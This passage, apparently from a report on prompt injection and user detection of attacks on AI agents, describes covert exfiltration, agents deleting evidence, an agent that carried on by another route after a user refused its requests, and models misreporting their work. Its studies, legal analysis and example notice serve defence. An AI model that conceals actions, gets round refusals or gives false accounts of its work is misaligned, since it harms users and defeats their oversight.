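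The newer results weaken one part of the argument. The commercial models in the role-confusion study were o4-mini and the GPT-5 family, all at least a year older than GPT-6 Astra. Later models may have learned in training to give more weight to the source of a text, or they may have learned a much longer list of attacks. The published success rates fit either explanation, and deciding between them would take something like Ye and colleagues' probe or new attacks designed for Astra.

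The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A falling success rate is evidence that attacks are getting harder, while the argument from design is about whether anyone can guarantee that they will fail. At 0.21% per attempt, an attacker who tried once on each of 10,000 agents would expect to hijack 21 of them. That might be tolerable for an agent that plans holidays, but not for one that can make bank transfers. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also reported attack success rates near zero, which is another reason for caution. Better training should make successful attacks rarer, but it is a poor reason to give an agent wider permissions.

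### Attacks that leave no trace in the reply

Some successful attacks are overt, meaning the agent's reply shows the user that something is wrong, for example because a summary consists of random numbers. Many injections on the public web are overt because the attackers want to disrupt the AI system and don't need to hide it.

In a covert attack, the agent does what the attacker wants and gives the user a normal reply. This is possible because the action and the reply are separate outputs. In the file-theft example, the agent uploads the file through a tool, then writes the accurate summary the user asked for, which need not mention the upload. The attacker can also use the planted text to tell the agent to leave the upload out, and an agent that has obeyed one planted instruction may well obey another.

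EchoLeak was designed to make an AI assistant include an image address containing private data in its reply. When the software displaying the reply automatically tried to load the image, it would send that address, and the data with it, to an outside server. The user might have noticed at most a missing picture.

A biased answer can be just as hard to spot. If a planted instruction makes an assistant favour one company's product, the reply looks like an ordinary recommendation. The agent steals nothing and uses no unusual tool, so there may be no suspicious action to find. The user would have to compare the answer with other sources to notice the bias.

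Asking the agent what it did isn't a reliable check. Even without an attacker, models sometimes misreport their work, for example by claiming to have run a test they never ran. According to Digital Applied, the rate of dishonest summaries in a coding test was 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. In OpenAI's tests, which used tasks chosen to provoke false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Newer models are more honest in these tests, but an attacker may have told a hijacked agent to conceal what it did.

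The software that runs the agent's commands can keep a better record than the model's own account, logging every file opened, message sent and address contacted. In the file-theft example, the log would include an upload to an unfamiliar server, which summarizing a web page doesn't require. The log helps only if the agent can't edit it and someone checks it. If data has already left the computer, even a quick check may come too late.

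## How often people notice an attack and which warnings help

When a hijacked agent gives a normal reply, the user can find the attack only by checking the agent's work. People tend to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias. Researchers have tested how often people notice attacks on agents, cars and web pages, and one team also compared warnings.

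### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested 303 people on HAT-Lab, a platform that simulates work with AI agents. Each person did three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. The tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the work and did not mention attacks. Something went wrong in every task:

| Task | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Hidden text made the agent spell "University" as "Universität" |
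| Choose a job candidate | Hidden text in a CV inflated the candidate's qualifications |
| Write a medical report | Hidden text made a patient's depression score dangerously high |
| Assess a candidate's code | A planted comment misled the agent about the code's quality |
| Answer a question with sources | A web page made the agent turn off its search tool and invent citations |
| Suggest a software package | A planted guide made the agent recommend a malicious package |
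| Book an appointment and a flight | The agent put private health details in the flight booking |
| Answer email | The agent sent personal data to an attacker and deleted the evidence |
| Compare transport prices | A tool's description made the agent add $10 to a competitor's fare |

The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the attacks worked in 98.9% of trial runs. Each participant saw one of three warnings:

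- A disclaimer appeared once, at the start.
- A reminder, with an icon and a short warning, accompanied every reply.
- An alert interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious, and the person had to acknowledge it before continuing.

The researchers then asked whether people had noticed anything unusual or questionable in each agent's output. "Yes" and "unsure" both counted as noticing the attack. To count as identifying it, a person also had to describe how it worked.

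With the disclaimer, people noticed 8.6% of attacks and identified 2.7%. Only 24% of them confirmed seeing the disclaimer. The constant reminder raised the share of attacks noticed to 20.0%. The alert, a dialog that stopped people at the suspicious output, raised it to 25.0% and the share identified to 17.2%, but people still reported nothing wrong three times out of four.

### Easy and difficult checks

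The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others.

| Task | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question with sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Write cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answer email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Compare transport prices | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. Someone who rereads a cover letter can spot "Universität" in seconds, and a citation is easy to look up. A false fare looks like any other fare, so the user has to find the real price elsewhere. In the email task, the agent had deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply, which left the user little to check.

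An alert makes people look at the output but gives them nothing to compare it with. It would probably help more if it included evidence, such as the competitor's own price or a log entry for the message the agent sent.

### Problems with the study

The description of the method lists groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results tables list 183, 60 and 60. The percentages fit the group sizes in the tables. If 99 people did three tasks each, they would give 297 answers, and no whole number of answers would round to 25.0%. Sixty people would give 180 answers, and 45 of those is exactly 25%.

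Random assignment to three equal groups would almost never put 183 of 303 people in one group. The researchers may have added the reminder and alert groups later, or assigned people in some other way. If so, the groups may have differed in more than their warnings.

The gap between the disclaimer and the alert is probably too large to be due to chance, even with the smaller groups, but the gap between the reminder and the alert could easily be. The comparison between tasks is also weak because the alert group had only about 20 people per task, so 15% is three people.

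The alert also assumes that something has already detected the attack. In practice, a detector would have to do this. Suppose attackers evade it 90% of the time, and people who get no alert notice 8.6% of attacks. The overall share noticed would then be

0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 8.6% ≈ 10.2%

which is hardly better than the disclaimer alone. The study gives no false-alarm rate for the alert. It also had no attack-free tasks for comparison, so it can't show how often people would have been suspicious of an agent that was working properly.

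The results may overstate how much people notice. The sample questionnaire asks whether the person noticed anything, then tells them about the manipulation and asks how severe it was. If every questionnaire did this, people already knew about one attack when they were asked about the next.

People rated the medical attack as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of such attacks. Li and colleagues conclude that people recognise risky tasks without acting more safely. But people gave this rating after learning about the attack, so it doesn't show what they were thinking while they worked.

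### Automation bias

Checking takes effort, and an agent that is usually right gives people little reason to keep doing it. One participant, a teacher, had believed AI output needed double or triple checking but decided after the session that "this was just fine". Others checked the first few items and trusted the rest if those were correct. If an agent produces 20 items and the user checks only the first three, the user will miss an attack on one randomly chosen item 85% of the time.

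Before the tasks, 97% of participants said they trusted AI at least moderately to do tasks correctly, and 76% said they often or always checked its output. Those who said they often or always checked noticed 8.26% of attacks, compared with 8.22% for those who said they checked less. Participants' confidence in spotting problems also made no measurable difference to how many attacks they noticed.

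People who had little trust in the output during a task noticed 23% of attacks, compared with 7% for the others. But people reported their trust after the task and may have lost it when they noticed something wrong, so this gap doesn't show that distrust helps. Past experience is better evidence because it came before the task. People who had run into problems with AI before, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed 9.5% of attacks, compared with 5.0% for those who hadn't.

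### Higher trust after a warning

Some people trusted agents more after the experiment, even though every agent they used had failed them. This was most common among those who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the attack. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These people seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was checking for threats and they didn't need to.

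Users may like a warning even when it doesn't protect them. In the alert group, people who missed the attacks rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, while those who noticed one rated it 3.96. Li and colleagues take the high ratings as evidence that people accept useful interruptions, but the alerts had not worked for the group that gave the higher ratings.

### Drivers

Drivers have much less time to check than office workers. For *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong surveyed 100 US car owners, showing them pictures of a stop sign and a road, with and without an attack. The car owners could tell the altered pictures from the clean ones but did not seem to realise that the alterations were attacks.

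Each person then watched one of two short videos of a simulated self-driving car. In the first, the car failed to recognise an altered stop sign and overshot it. Of the 57 people who saw this video, 54 wrote that the car had stopped at the sign, and only three described the sign as malicious. In the second, a dirty-looking patch on the road made the car swerve into a truck. Of the 43 people who saw this video, most blamed a fault in the AI, several thought the patch was ice or water, and 34 wanted the car to give some kind of alert.

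The designers of those road patches also surveyed 100 people. Even with the most visible patch, fewer than 25% decided to take over driving before the attack took effect.

Subtle changes to a car's camera data are harder still to notice. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people in a parked car recorded driving videos on the car's monitor and asked whether anything abnormal would make them take control. Nobody said yes for the two subtlest versions of the attack, and fewer than 20% of the same people did when shown enlarged still frames. But 80% said they would take control after seeing a picture of a printed patch from an earlier attack, designed to be placed on the back of a truck.

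The studies had different results on how noticeable a printed attack is, with takeover rates of 80% for the truck patch and under 25% for the road patch. This is most likely because dirt on a road has an ordinary explanation and a strange picture on a truck doesn't. The researchers' instructions probably matter too, since Zhou and colleagues told people to look for something abnormal. None of the participants were driving, so the rates measure what they thought they would do.

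Even a driver who notices an attack may be too late to avoid a crash. In a test by Zhou and colleagues with a real car and a mock vehicle, the collision warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact, while an average driver needs about 2.5 seconds to react. In the road-patch tests on a real car, the warning sounded in only five of ten collisions, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Zhou and colleagues also report that simulated drivers stopped cruder attacks, using software that took over when the change to the picture passed a set size.

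### Phishing pages that evade detectors

A phishing page has to fool both a detector and a person, and changes that help it fool one may make it harder to fool the other. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed 470 people screenshots of genuine and fake pages. The fakes were ordinary phishing pages for half the participants and pages that had evaded a detector for the other half. The researchers told everyone the study was about phishing, so the results are probably close to the best users can do.

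| Type of page | Correctly recognised |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing page | 51% |
| Real page that evaded a commercial detector | 63% |
| Laboratory page with added typos | 85% |
| Laboratory page with a visible password | 56% |
| Laboratory page with extra images at the bottom | 53% |
| Laboratory page with a new background | 50% |

People recognised 62% of the pages that had evaded a detector as phishing. They were good at spotting typos but often overlooked much larger visual changes. Only three of 89 analysed comments on pages with a new background mentioned the background. Many people still recognised these pages as phishing, but for reasons other than the change that had fooled the detector. An attacker who avoids typos can therefore fool the detector without making users more suspicious.

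Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues didn't tell the 126 participants in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023) that the study was about phishing. Participants saw two genuine pages and 18 real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each page belonged to a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5.

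Those results look much worse than the 63% that Yuan and colleagues found for similar pages, but the two studies measured different things. Someone might agree that a page shows a popular brand because of its logo without believing the page is genuine. The pages also differed, and Draganovic and colleagues deliberately put the most convincing ones first. Still, not expecting an attack probably explains much of the gap.

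Both studies found that familiarity with a brand didn't protect people. In the larger study, people who often visited a brand's website were slightly worse at recognising fakes of it, and in the smaller one, people who knew a brand were easier to deceive. Yuan and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the reason.

### Technical experts

In HAT-Lab, people with technical jobs noticed fewer attacks than others did, whichever warning they saw. The rates were 6.8% versus 9.6% with the disclaimer, 18.4% versus 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% versus 26.5% with the alert. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of those with technical jobs in the disclaimer group noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others.

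Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge the quality of the result and assume that the process behind it is sound. A programmer might check that the suggested code works without asking why the agent chose that package. This explanation is plausible, but they report no significance test for the gap between experts and others, which could be due to chance. The figures for the malicious package would fit 0 of 22 experts and 3 of 37 others noticing the attack.

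The phishing studies did not find that technical experts were easier to deceive. Draganovic and colleagues found that IT experts were more sceptical than amateurs overall, although they did no better on the first four pages. In the larger study, computing and security knowledge had no significant effect. The results for education were also mixed. People with a master's degree or doctorate did worse in HAT-Lab, while university graduates were more suspicious of the phishing pages. Technical expertise clearly isn't reliable protection, but the evidence that it makes people easier to deceive is weak.

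### Knowing what to look for

In *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024) tested the same people before and after telling them about an attack. The 78 participants, who had computing backgrounds, had to work out why an image-recognition model was performing badly. Its training pictures contained hidden images, so a photo of a dog, for example, turned into one of a cat when software shrank it. Most participants suspected the pictures, but only two said someone had tampered with them.

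The researchers then explained the attack, described the small dots it leaves behind and showed seven more pictures. People marked 57% of the altered ones as altered, but also 37% of the clean ones. The explanation seems to have made them more suspicious but not much better at telling the two apart. If 1 picture in 100 were altered, only about 1.5% of the pictures they marked would be altered.

The results of these studies depend heavily on what people expected:

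| What people saw | People | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agents, with a disclaimer | 183 | Whether anything was unusual, after the tasks | Noticed 8.6% of attacks |
| Pictures with hidden images | 78 | Why a model was performing badly | 2 people named tampering |
| Video of an altered stop sign | 57 | What happened | 3 people called the sign malicious |
| Subtle changes to a car's video | 30 | Whether anything abnormal would make them take over | 0% would take over |
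| Phishing pages that evaded a detector | 235 | Whether each page was phishing | Recognised 62% |

Real users rarely expect an attack, so the first three rows are probably closest to everyday conditions. A study that asks people to find the fake mostly measures whether the fake is visible rather than whether anyone would think to look for it.

### Practice with simulated attacks

Li and colleagues propose training people with simulated attacks. More than 90% of the people who noticed an attack in the reminder and alert groups said they would be more cautious in future. But they said this straight after the experiment, and nobody tested them again. Such statements may be unreliable, because people in the same study who said they often checked AI output were no better at noticing attacks. The figure also excludes people who noticed nothing, who need the training most.

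The phishing studies offer only slight support for training. In the larger one, people who already knew about phishing were 3.6 percentage points more accurate. In the smaller one, participants became more suspicious as they went on, experts more than amateurs, but the fakes also became more obvious.

Practice at spotting attacks may work better than an explanation because people find out what they personally miss. To test this, researchers would have to bring people back weeks later and give them a mixture of attacks and normal tasks. Without the normal tasks, training that made people distrust everything would look like a success.

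### Approval prompts and alarm fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they act. Unlike a warning about finished work, an approval prompt can stop a file from leaving the computer, but only if the user reads and understands it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

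Alarm fatigue is the loss of attention caused by repeated alarms that are mostly false or unimportant. At 10 seconds each, 300 approval prompts take 50 minutes to read. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, a user must read for nearly three hours, on average, to find one. Approving everything can seem reasonable even to a careful person. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

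The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research showing that few people read or understand the permission screens they see when installing an app. People also tend to accept consent requests that look familiar. HAT-Lab probably could not measure this effect, because participants used the agents for less than half an hour. A month of false alarms may leave people paying little attention to an alert that helped them at first.

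An agent's request may also lack the information a user needs to judge it. Suppose an agent asks to copy a customer list to a shared folder, and an hour later asks to give a supplier access to that folder. Each request may seem harmless, but together they leak the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also cites work showing that an agent may carry out a different action from the one the user approved.

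Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the person could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit. The study suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and that agents should ask for extra confirmation when it can't. This would help users save their attention for the requests that matter most.

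Another approach is to ask users for approval less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervise an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day. Some approve every action, some let the assistant decide when to ask, and others set standing rules in advance. Letting the assistant decide is risky under attack, because a hijacked assistant may not ask. Standing rules avoid this if ordinary software enforces them, but the user has to foresee what might go wrong.

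### The user as a safeguard

Li and colleagues describe the user as the last line of defence, but by their own figures it is a weak one. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time. If the user got an alert every time, noticed a quarter of the successful attacks and stopped all of those, the rate would fall only to about 6.4%. In practice it would fall by less, because some attacks do their damage before the user sees the output.

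Users help most when a check takes a few seconds, comes before an action that can't be undone, and isn't needed often. Confirming a payment to a new recipient is one such check, if the prompt shows the real name and amount. Users can do very little about a false LiDAR signal or a faint change to camera data, since they may never see it. For those attacks, and for agents that handle large amounts of text, protection has to come from the system's design.

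A large group of users can still notice what most individuals miss. If each person has an independent 2.7% chance of identifying an attack, the chance that at least one person in 100 does so is

1 − 0.973¹⁰⁰ ≈ 94%

The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overlook the same things. But an attack that reaches thousands of users has a good chance of being discovered if those who notice it can easily report it and the operator acts on the reports. Someone who is the only target can't rely on other users to report the attack.

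## What operators tell users and what the law requires

Operators can't rely on users to notice attacks, but they can tell users what to look for. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is little help against spoofing because it omits that someone may be causing the mistakes on purpose. Users need to know which inputs an outsider can control, what a successful attack looks like, and which actions they can't undo. They also need a separate way to check results and ways to stop the system and report problems.

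### What a user needs to know

The answers depend on the system:

| | Email agent | Driver assistance | Satellite navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs an outsider can control | Emails, attachments, shared files, web pages | Signs, road markings, light that reaches the sensors | Satellite signals |
| Signs of an attack | A message, upload or login nobody asked for, or no sign at all | A sign missing from the display, a sign that isn't on the road, braking for nothing | A sudden jump in position or time, instruments that disagree |
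| Actions nobody can undo | Sending data outside, paying, permanently deleting files | A collision | A grounding, or a flight into closed airspace |
| Separate check | Sent folder, activity log, a phone call | The driver's own view of the road | Radar, ground beacons, inertial sensors |
| How to stop and report | Stop the task, disconnect the account, tell the security team | Take over, tell the manufacturer | Switch to other instruments, tell traffic control |

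A list of warning signs can mislead users into assuming that an output with none of them is safe, so operators should also warn them that a covert attack may leave no visible signs.

A separate check has to avoid the channel the attacker may control, so asking the agent itself doesn't count. Phoning a supplier to confirm new bank details helps only if the number comes from somewhere other than the email.

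Users also need to know that stopping a task may not cancel its future runs or sign the agent out of websites. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since withdrawn in favour of ChatGPT Work, describes how users could set a task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly, and how the agent's browser stayed logged in to websites between sessions. Someone who stopped a suspicious task could therefore still have it scheduled to run the next morning with the same access. Deleting the conversation also deleted the screenshots of what the agent had done. The safe order was to stop the task, cancel the schedule, sign out of the websites and report the problem before deleting anything.

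### How product documents describe the risk

AI companies acknowledge that prompt injection is a risk. On the same help page, OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find a restaurant by checking a calendar and recent emails. The agent comes across a malicious comment telling it to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to another website. OpenAI lists its safeguards and adds that they "don't eliminate all risks". Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes prompt injection as the biggest risk for AI tools that use a browser. In a post about Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection".

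Advice on how to respond varies in quality. OpenAI told users of the old agent to stop a task "if something seems suspicious", which leaves them to work out what counts as suspicious. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, which covers a current product, more specifically advises users to stop if ChatGPT opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information, and to check website addresses and confirmation requests. A person can recognise a wrong site at a glance, but would have to look up the facts to spot incorrect information.

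OpenAI warned users of the old agent against open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything." A broad instruction makes it easier for hidden content to mislead the model, according to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*. It also makes an attack harder to spot. A password reset is clearly out of place if the user asked only for draft replies to three colleagues, but an agent told to handle everything might have a legitimate reason for one.

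Driver-assistance manuals emphasize the driver's responsibility. Tesla's owner's manual, for example, has told drivers never to depend on the car's traffic-light and stop-sign feature when deciding whether to stop. Manuals also commonly list conditions that impair the cameras, such as glare, dirt and heavy rain. They tend not to discuss deliberate attacks, but a driver who watches for stop signs will stop whether the car missed the sign because of rain or a sticker. The advice is less useful against a phantom obstacle, since the car may brake before the driver can work out why.

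Official guidance to pilots is more practical. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's bulletin on satellite interference describes effects that crews may see, including false terrain warnings. It recommends that they monitor their position with aids that don't use satellites and promptly report any problem. The recommendations aren't binding. False terrain warnings are especially hard to give advice about, because a crew used to dismissing them could also dismiss a real one. Pilots have independent instruments and regular training, which most people who use an email agent don't have.

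### Limits shown at the moment they matter

A confirmation prompt tells the user about an action while they can still prevent it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the old agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the test cases overall where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The agent asked before 100% of payments and permission changes, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

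Taking the 91.0% at face value, and assuming each action is independent, the chance that the agent would skip at least one prompt in 20 relevant actions is

1 − 0.91²⁰ ≈ 85%

The agent may therefore have done something important even if the user saw no prompt. OpenAI also designed the test to measure protection against the agent's own mistakes, not against attacks. A hijacked agent might not ask the user first, so ordinary software should show the prompt whenever the agent tries to send something or pay.

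Products also differ in which actions need approval. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. This rule is easy to remember, but it may produce many approval prompts, and it doesn't clearly cover reading. An agent could leak a password by putting it in the address of a web page it opens, and opening a page may not count as sending anything.

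The same company may set different approval rules for different customers. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents in company workspaces need human approval by default for actions that change data, but the person who builds an agent can change this. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Always allow" setting that stops repeated prompts for some actions. Some personal accounts have this setting, but members of managed workspaces don't. Employees can't tell from the product's name which actions will trigger a prompt, so the operator has to tell them.

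A supervised mode makes the user stay while the agent works. OpenAI's old agent had a Watch Mode that paused it on sensitive websites, such as banking or email sites, when the user became inactive or left the conversation. Software can check that someone is there, but not that they are paying attention. Watch Mode applied only when the agent used its visual browser, so it presumably didn't cover email that the agent read through a direct connection.

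Restricted permissions work without anyone having to notice an attack. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's access to the web and outside services. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* reports that the setting reached business customers in February 2026 and began reaching personal accounts in June. It makes stolen data harder to send out, but doesn't try to detect the malicious instruction. This suits covert attacks, though it also makes ChatGPT less useful for tasks that need the web.

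OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the label appears in its coding tool, Codex, on the screen where a developer turns on internet access, with an explanation of what will change and when such access is appropriate. This is probably a better time for an explanation than the middle of a task, when there may be hundreds of approval prompts, because the developer makes this decision only once and can take time over it.

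The old agent was off by default in Enterprise workspaces, and administrators could limit it to certain roles and apps or ask OpenAI to block websites. But the compliance logs recorded only conversations, not individual actions such as requests to apps. An administrator who checked those logs after a covert attack would have seen the agent's normal reply but not the upload.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

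The EU's AI Act turns some of this advice into law, mainly for uses it classifies as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. Under the Act, the organisation that develops a system is the "provider" and the one that uses it is the "deployer". In most of the cases here, the operator is the deployer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, partly because technical standards were late.

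| Article | Main duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Support staff's understanding of AI | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 13 | Supply instructions for use | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Make human oversight possible | Providers of high-risk systems | Same dates |
| 15 | Ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Providers of high-risk systems | Same dates |
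| 26 | Follow the instructions and assign competent overseers | Deployers of high-risk systems | Same dates |

The 2027 date applies to listed uses, such as recruitment, and the 2028 date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 15.

According to the European Commission's page on *Article 13*, a provider's instructions must state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it tested for, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. A provider that knows printed patches fool its camera system would presumably have to disclose this. But the instructions go to the deployer, not the person using the system. Article 26 partly addresses this gap. It requires deployers to use the system as instructed and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, according to Eduverse's *Obligations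 of providers and deployers*.

According to the European Commission's page on *Article 14*, overseers must be able to detect anomalies, override the system's output and halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since participants in the HAT-Lab experiment who said they often checked AI output noticed no more attacks than other participants.

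Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Requiring two people gives less protection than it appears to if both judge the same fake picture.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act deals most directly with spoofing. High-risk systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their "use, outputs or performance", according to the European Commission's page on *Article 15*. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples ("inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"). The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but the general duty seems broad enough to cover it. The article sets no maximum attack success rate, but providers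 must reach an "appropriate" level, and the Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks for measuring it.

Many of the systems that attackers spoof fall outside these duties:

- An agent that drafts ordinary email isn't normally high-risk, though one that screens job applications probably is.
- The Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those used only to confirm that people are who they claim to be, so a bank's selfie check is generally not on it.
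- Articles 13 to 15 don't apply directly to AI in cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. For aviation, regulators must take the high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules.
- Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

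A high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it satisfies certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on digital products. This saves companies from proving the same thing twice. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act added a reference to this rule, as the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. How well the rule protects against spoofing will depend on whether assessors under the Cyber Resilience Act test the model itself as well as the software around it.

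For most office agents, the relevant duty is therefore Article 4, which covers every AI system, including ordinary chatbots. It used to require organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026, they only have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", without guaranteeing any particular level. EU lawmakers said the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies.

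*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that Article 4 requires no standard course, certificate or AI officer. The regulator still recommends keeping records of any training, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. National authorities were due to start enforcing Article 4 on 3 August 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, which describes Commission guidance from before the amendment. Article 4 does not mention spoofing, so an organisation could probably comply with a general course that never covers it.

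### Voluntary guidance

Guidance elsewhere deals more directly with what users should know, but it is voluntary. In the US, NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations plan how to collect reports from users, let people override a system and respond to incidents. NIST's attack taxonomy, also voluntary, is written for developers and security staff rather than users.

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Under the code, operators should give users accessible guidance that covers a system's limitations and how it might fail, and should support users affected by a security incident. The European standards body ETSI later based a technical standard on the code. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, also covers information for users and communication about incidents.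 Organisations can seek certification against it, but it is not a legal requirement.

These documents could still matter because a large customer can write a voluntary standard into a contract. They leave the wording of the notice to the operator.

### Objections to telling users

Disclosure may help attackers. OpenAI left the details of successful attacks out of its 2025 system card to avoid giving "a roadmap for future attackers". It is reasonable to withhold an attack's exact wording, a detector's threshold or the type of mask that a particular face check misses, and users don't need these details. But many employees may not know that an email can contain instructions to an AI system, and warning them would tell attackers nothing new.

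Keeping weaknesses secret also makes it harder for operators to decide what an agent may do. Anthropic gives this as one reason for publishing its attack success rates. Secrecy may not provide much protection either, as Nasr and colleagues found with a defence that relied on a secret prompt. An operator can tell users the general principle and share technical details only with its security staff and the provider, which needs them to fix the weakness.

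The objection that warnings shift blame to users is harder to answer. Once a company has told people to monitor an agent, it can point to that advice when something goes wrong, even though most people in the HAT-Lab experiment missed the attacks. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes an expert who complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". Willison similarly fears that several imperfect layers of technical safeguards give "a false sense of security" when a determined attacker can still get through.

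The AI Act partly addresses this objection by requiring providers to make high-risk systems robust, with human oversight as an addition. But those duties haven't started, and they won't apply to most office agents. Meanwhile, operators can check whether a busy person could do what each line of a notice says. Software should handle anything that person couldn't do, such as spotting hidden text in every email. A written promise that staff won't be disciplined for missing an attack would also help.

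People don't read long notices. Even the short disclaimer in HAT-Lab went largely unnoticed. The help page for OpenAI's old agent put its safety advice after sections on message limits, apps and scheduling. Article 13 requires instructions that are "concise" and "complete", which is hard to do in one document. An operator can keep the full instructions for the people responsible for the system, give everyone else a notice that fits on one screen, and repeat the most important line where people make the decision.

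### An example notice for an email agent

The following example notice is for an invented company. Its agent reads staff email, drafts replies and sends them outside the company only after a staff member approves them.

| Line in the notice | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| Anyone who emails you can hide instructions for the assistant, and it may follow them. | Staff may think that only links and attachments are dangerous. Here, an email can do harm as soon as the assistant reads it. |
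| Its reply to you may look normal even if this has happened. | Without this line, a good summary could reassure people when it shouldn't. |
| Ask for one specific task. Don't ask it to handle your whole inbox. | A narrow request gives planted text less room to mislead the agent, and makes an extra action easier to notice. |
| Before you approve an email, check the address and the attachments. You can't get it back. | Both checks take seconds, and this is the last chance to stop a leak. |
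| Confirm new bank details by phone, using a number from our supplier list. | The attacker may have written the email, including any phone number in it. |
| If it does something you didn't ask for, press Stop and call the security desk on 4000. Don't delete anything. | Staff can recognise an action they didn't request more easily than something "suspicious". The security team will need the evidence. |
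| Call even if you aren't sure. You won't get into trouble for a false alarm or for missing an attack. | People who fear blame may stay silent, which leaves colleagues exposed to the same email. |

The notice is just over 100 words, so most people can read it in about half a minute. It contains nothing that would help someone write a better attack.

Several lines are true only if the company sets up the system to match. Ordinary software has to block any outside email that nobody has approved. The Stop button should cancel scheduled tasks and cut off the agent's access to the mailbox, so that staff don't have to remember these steps. The approval prompt should repeat the line about addresses and attachments, and get the addresses and attachments it shows from the mail software rather than from the agent's description. The security desk needs a way to suspend the agent for everyone, since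 the attacker may have sent the same email to the whole company.
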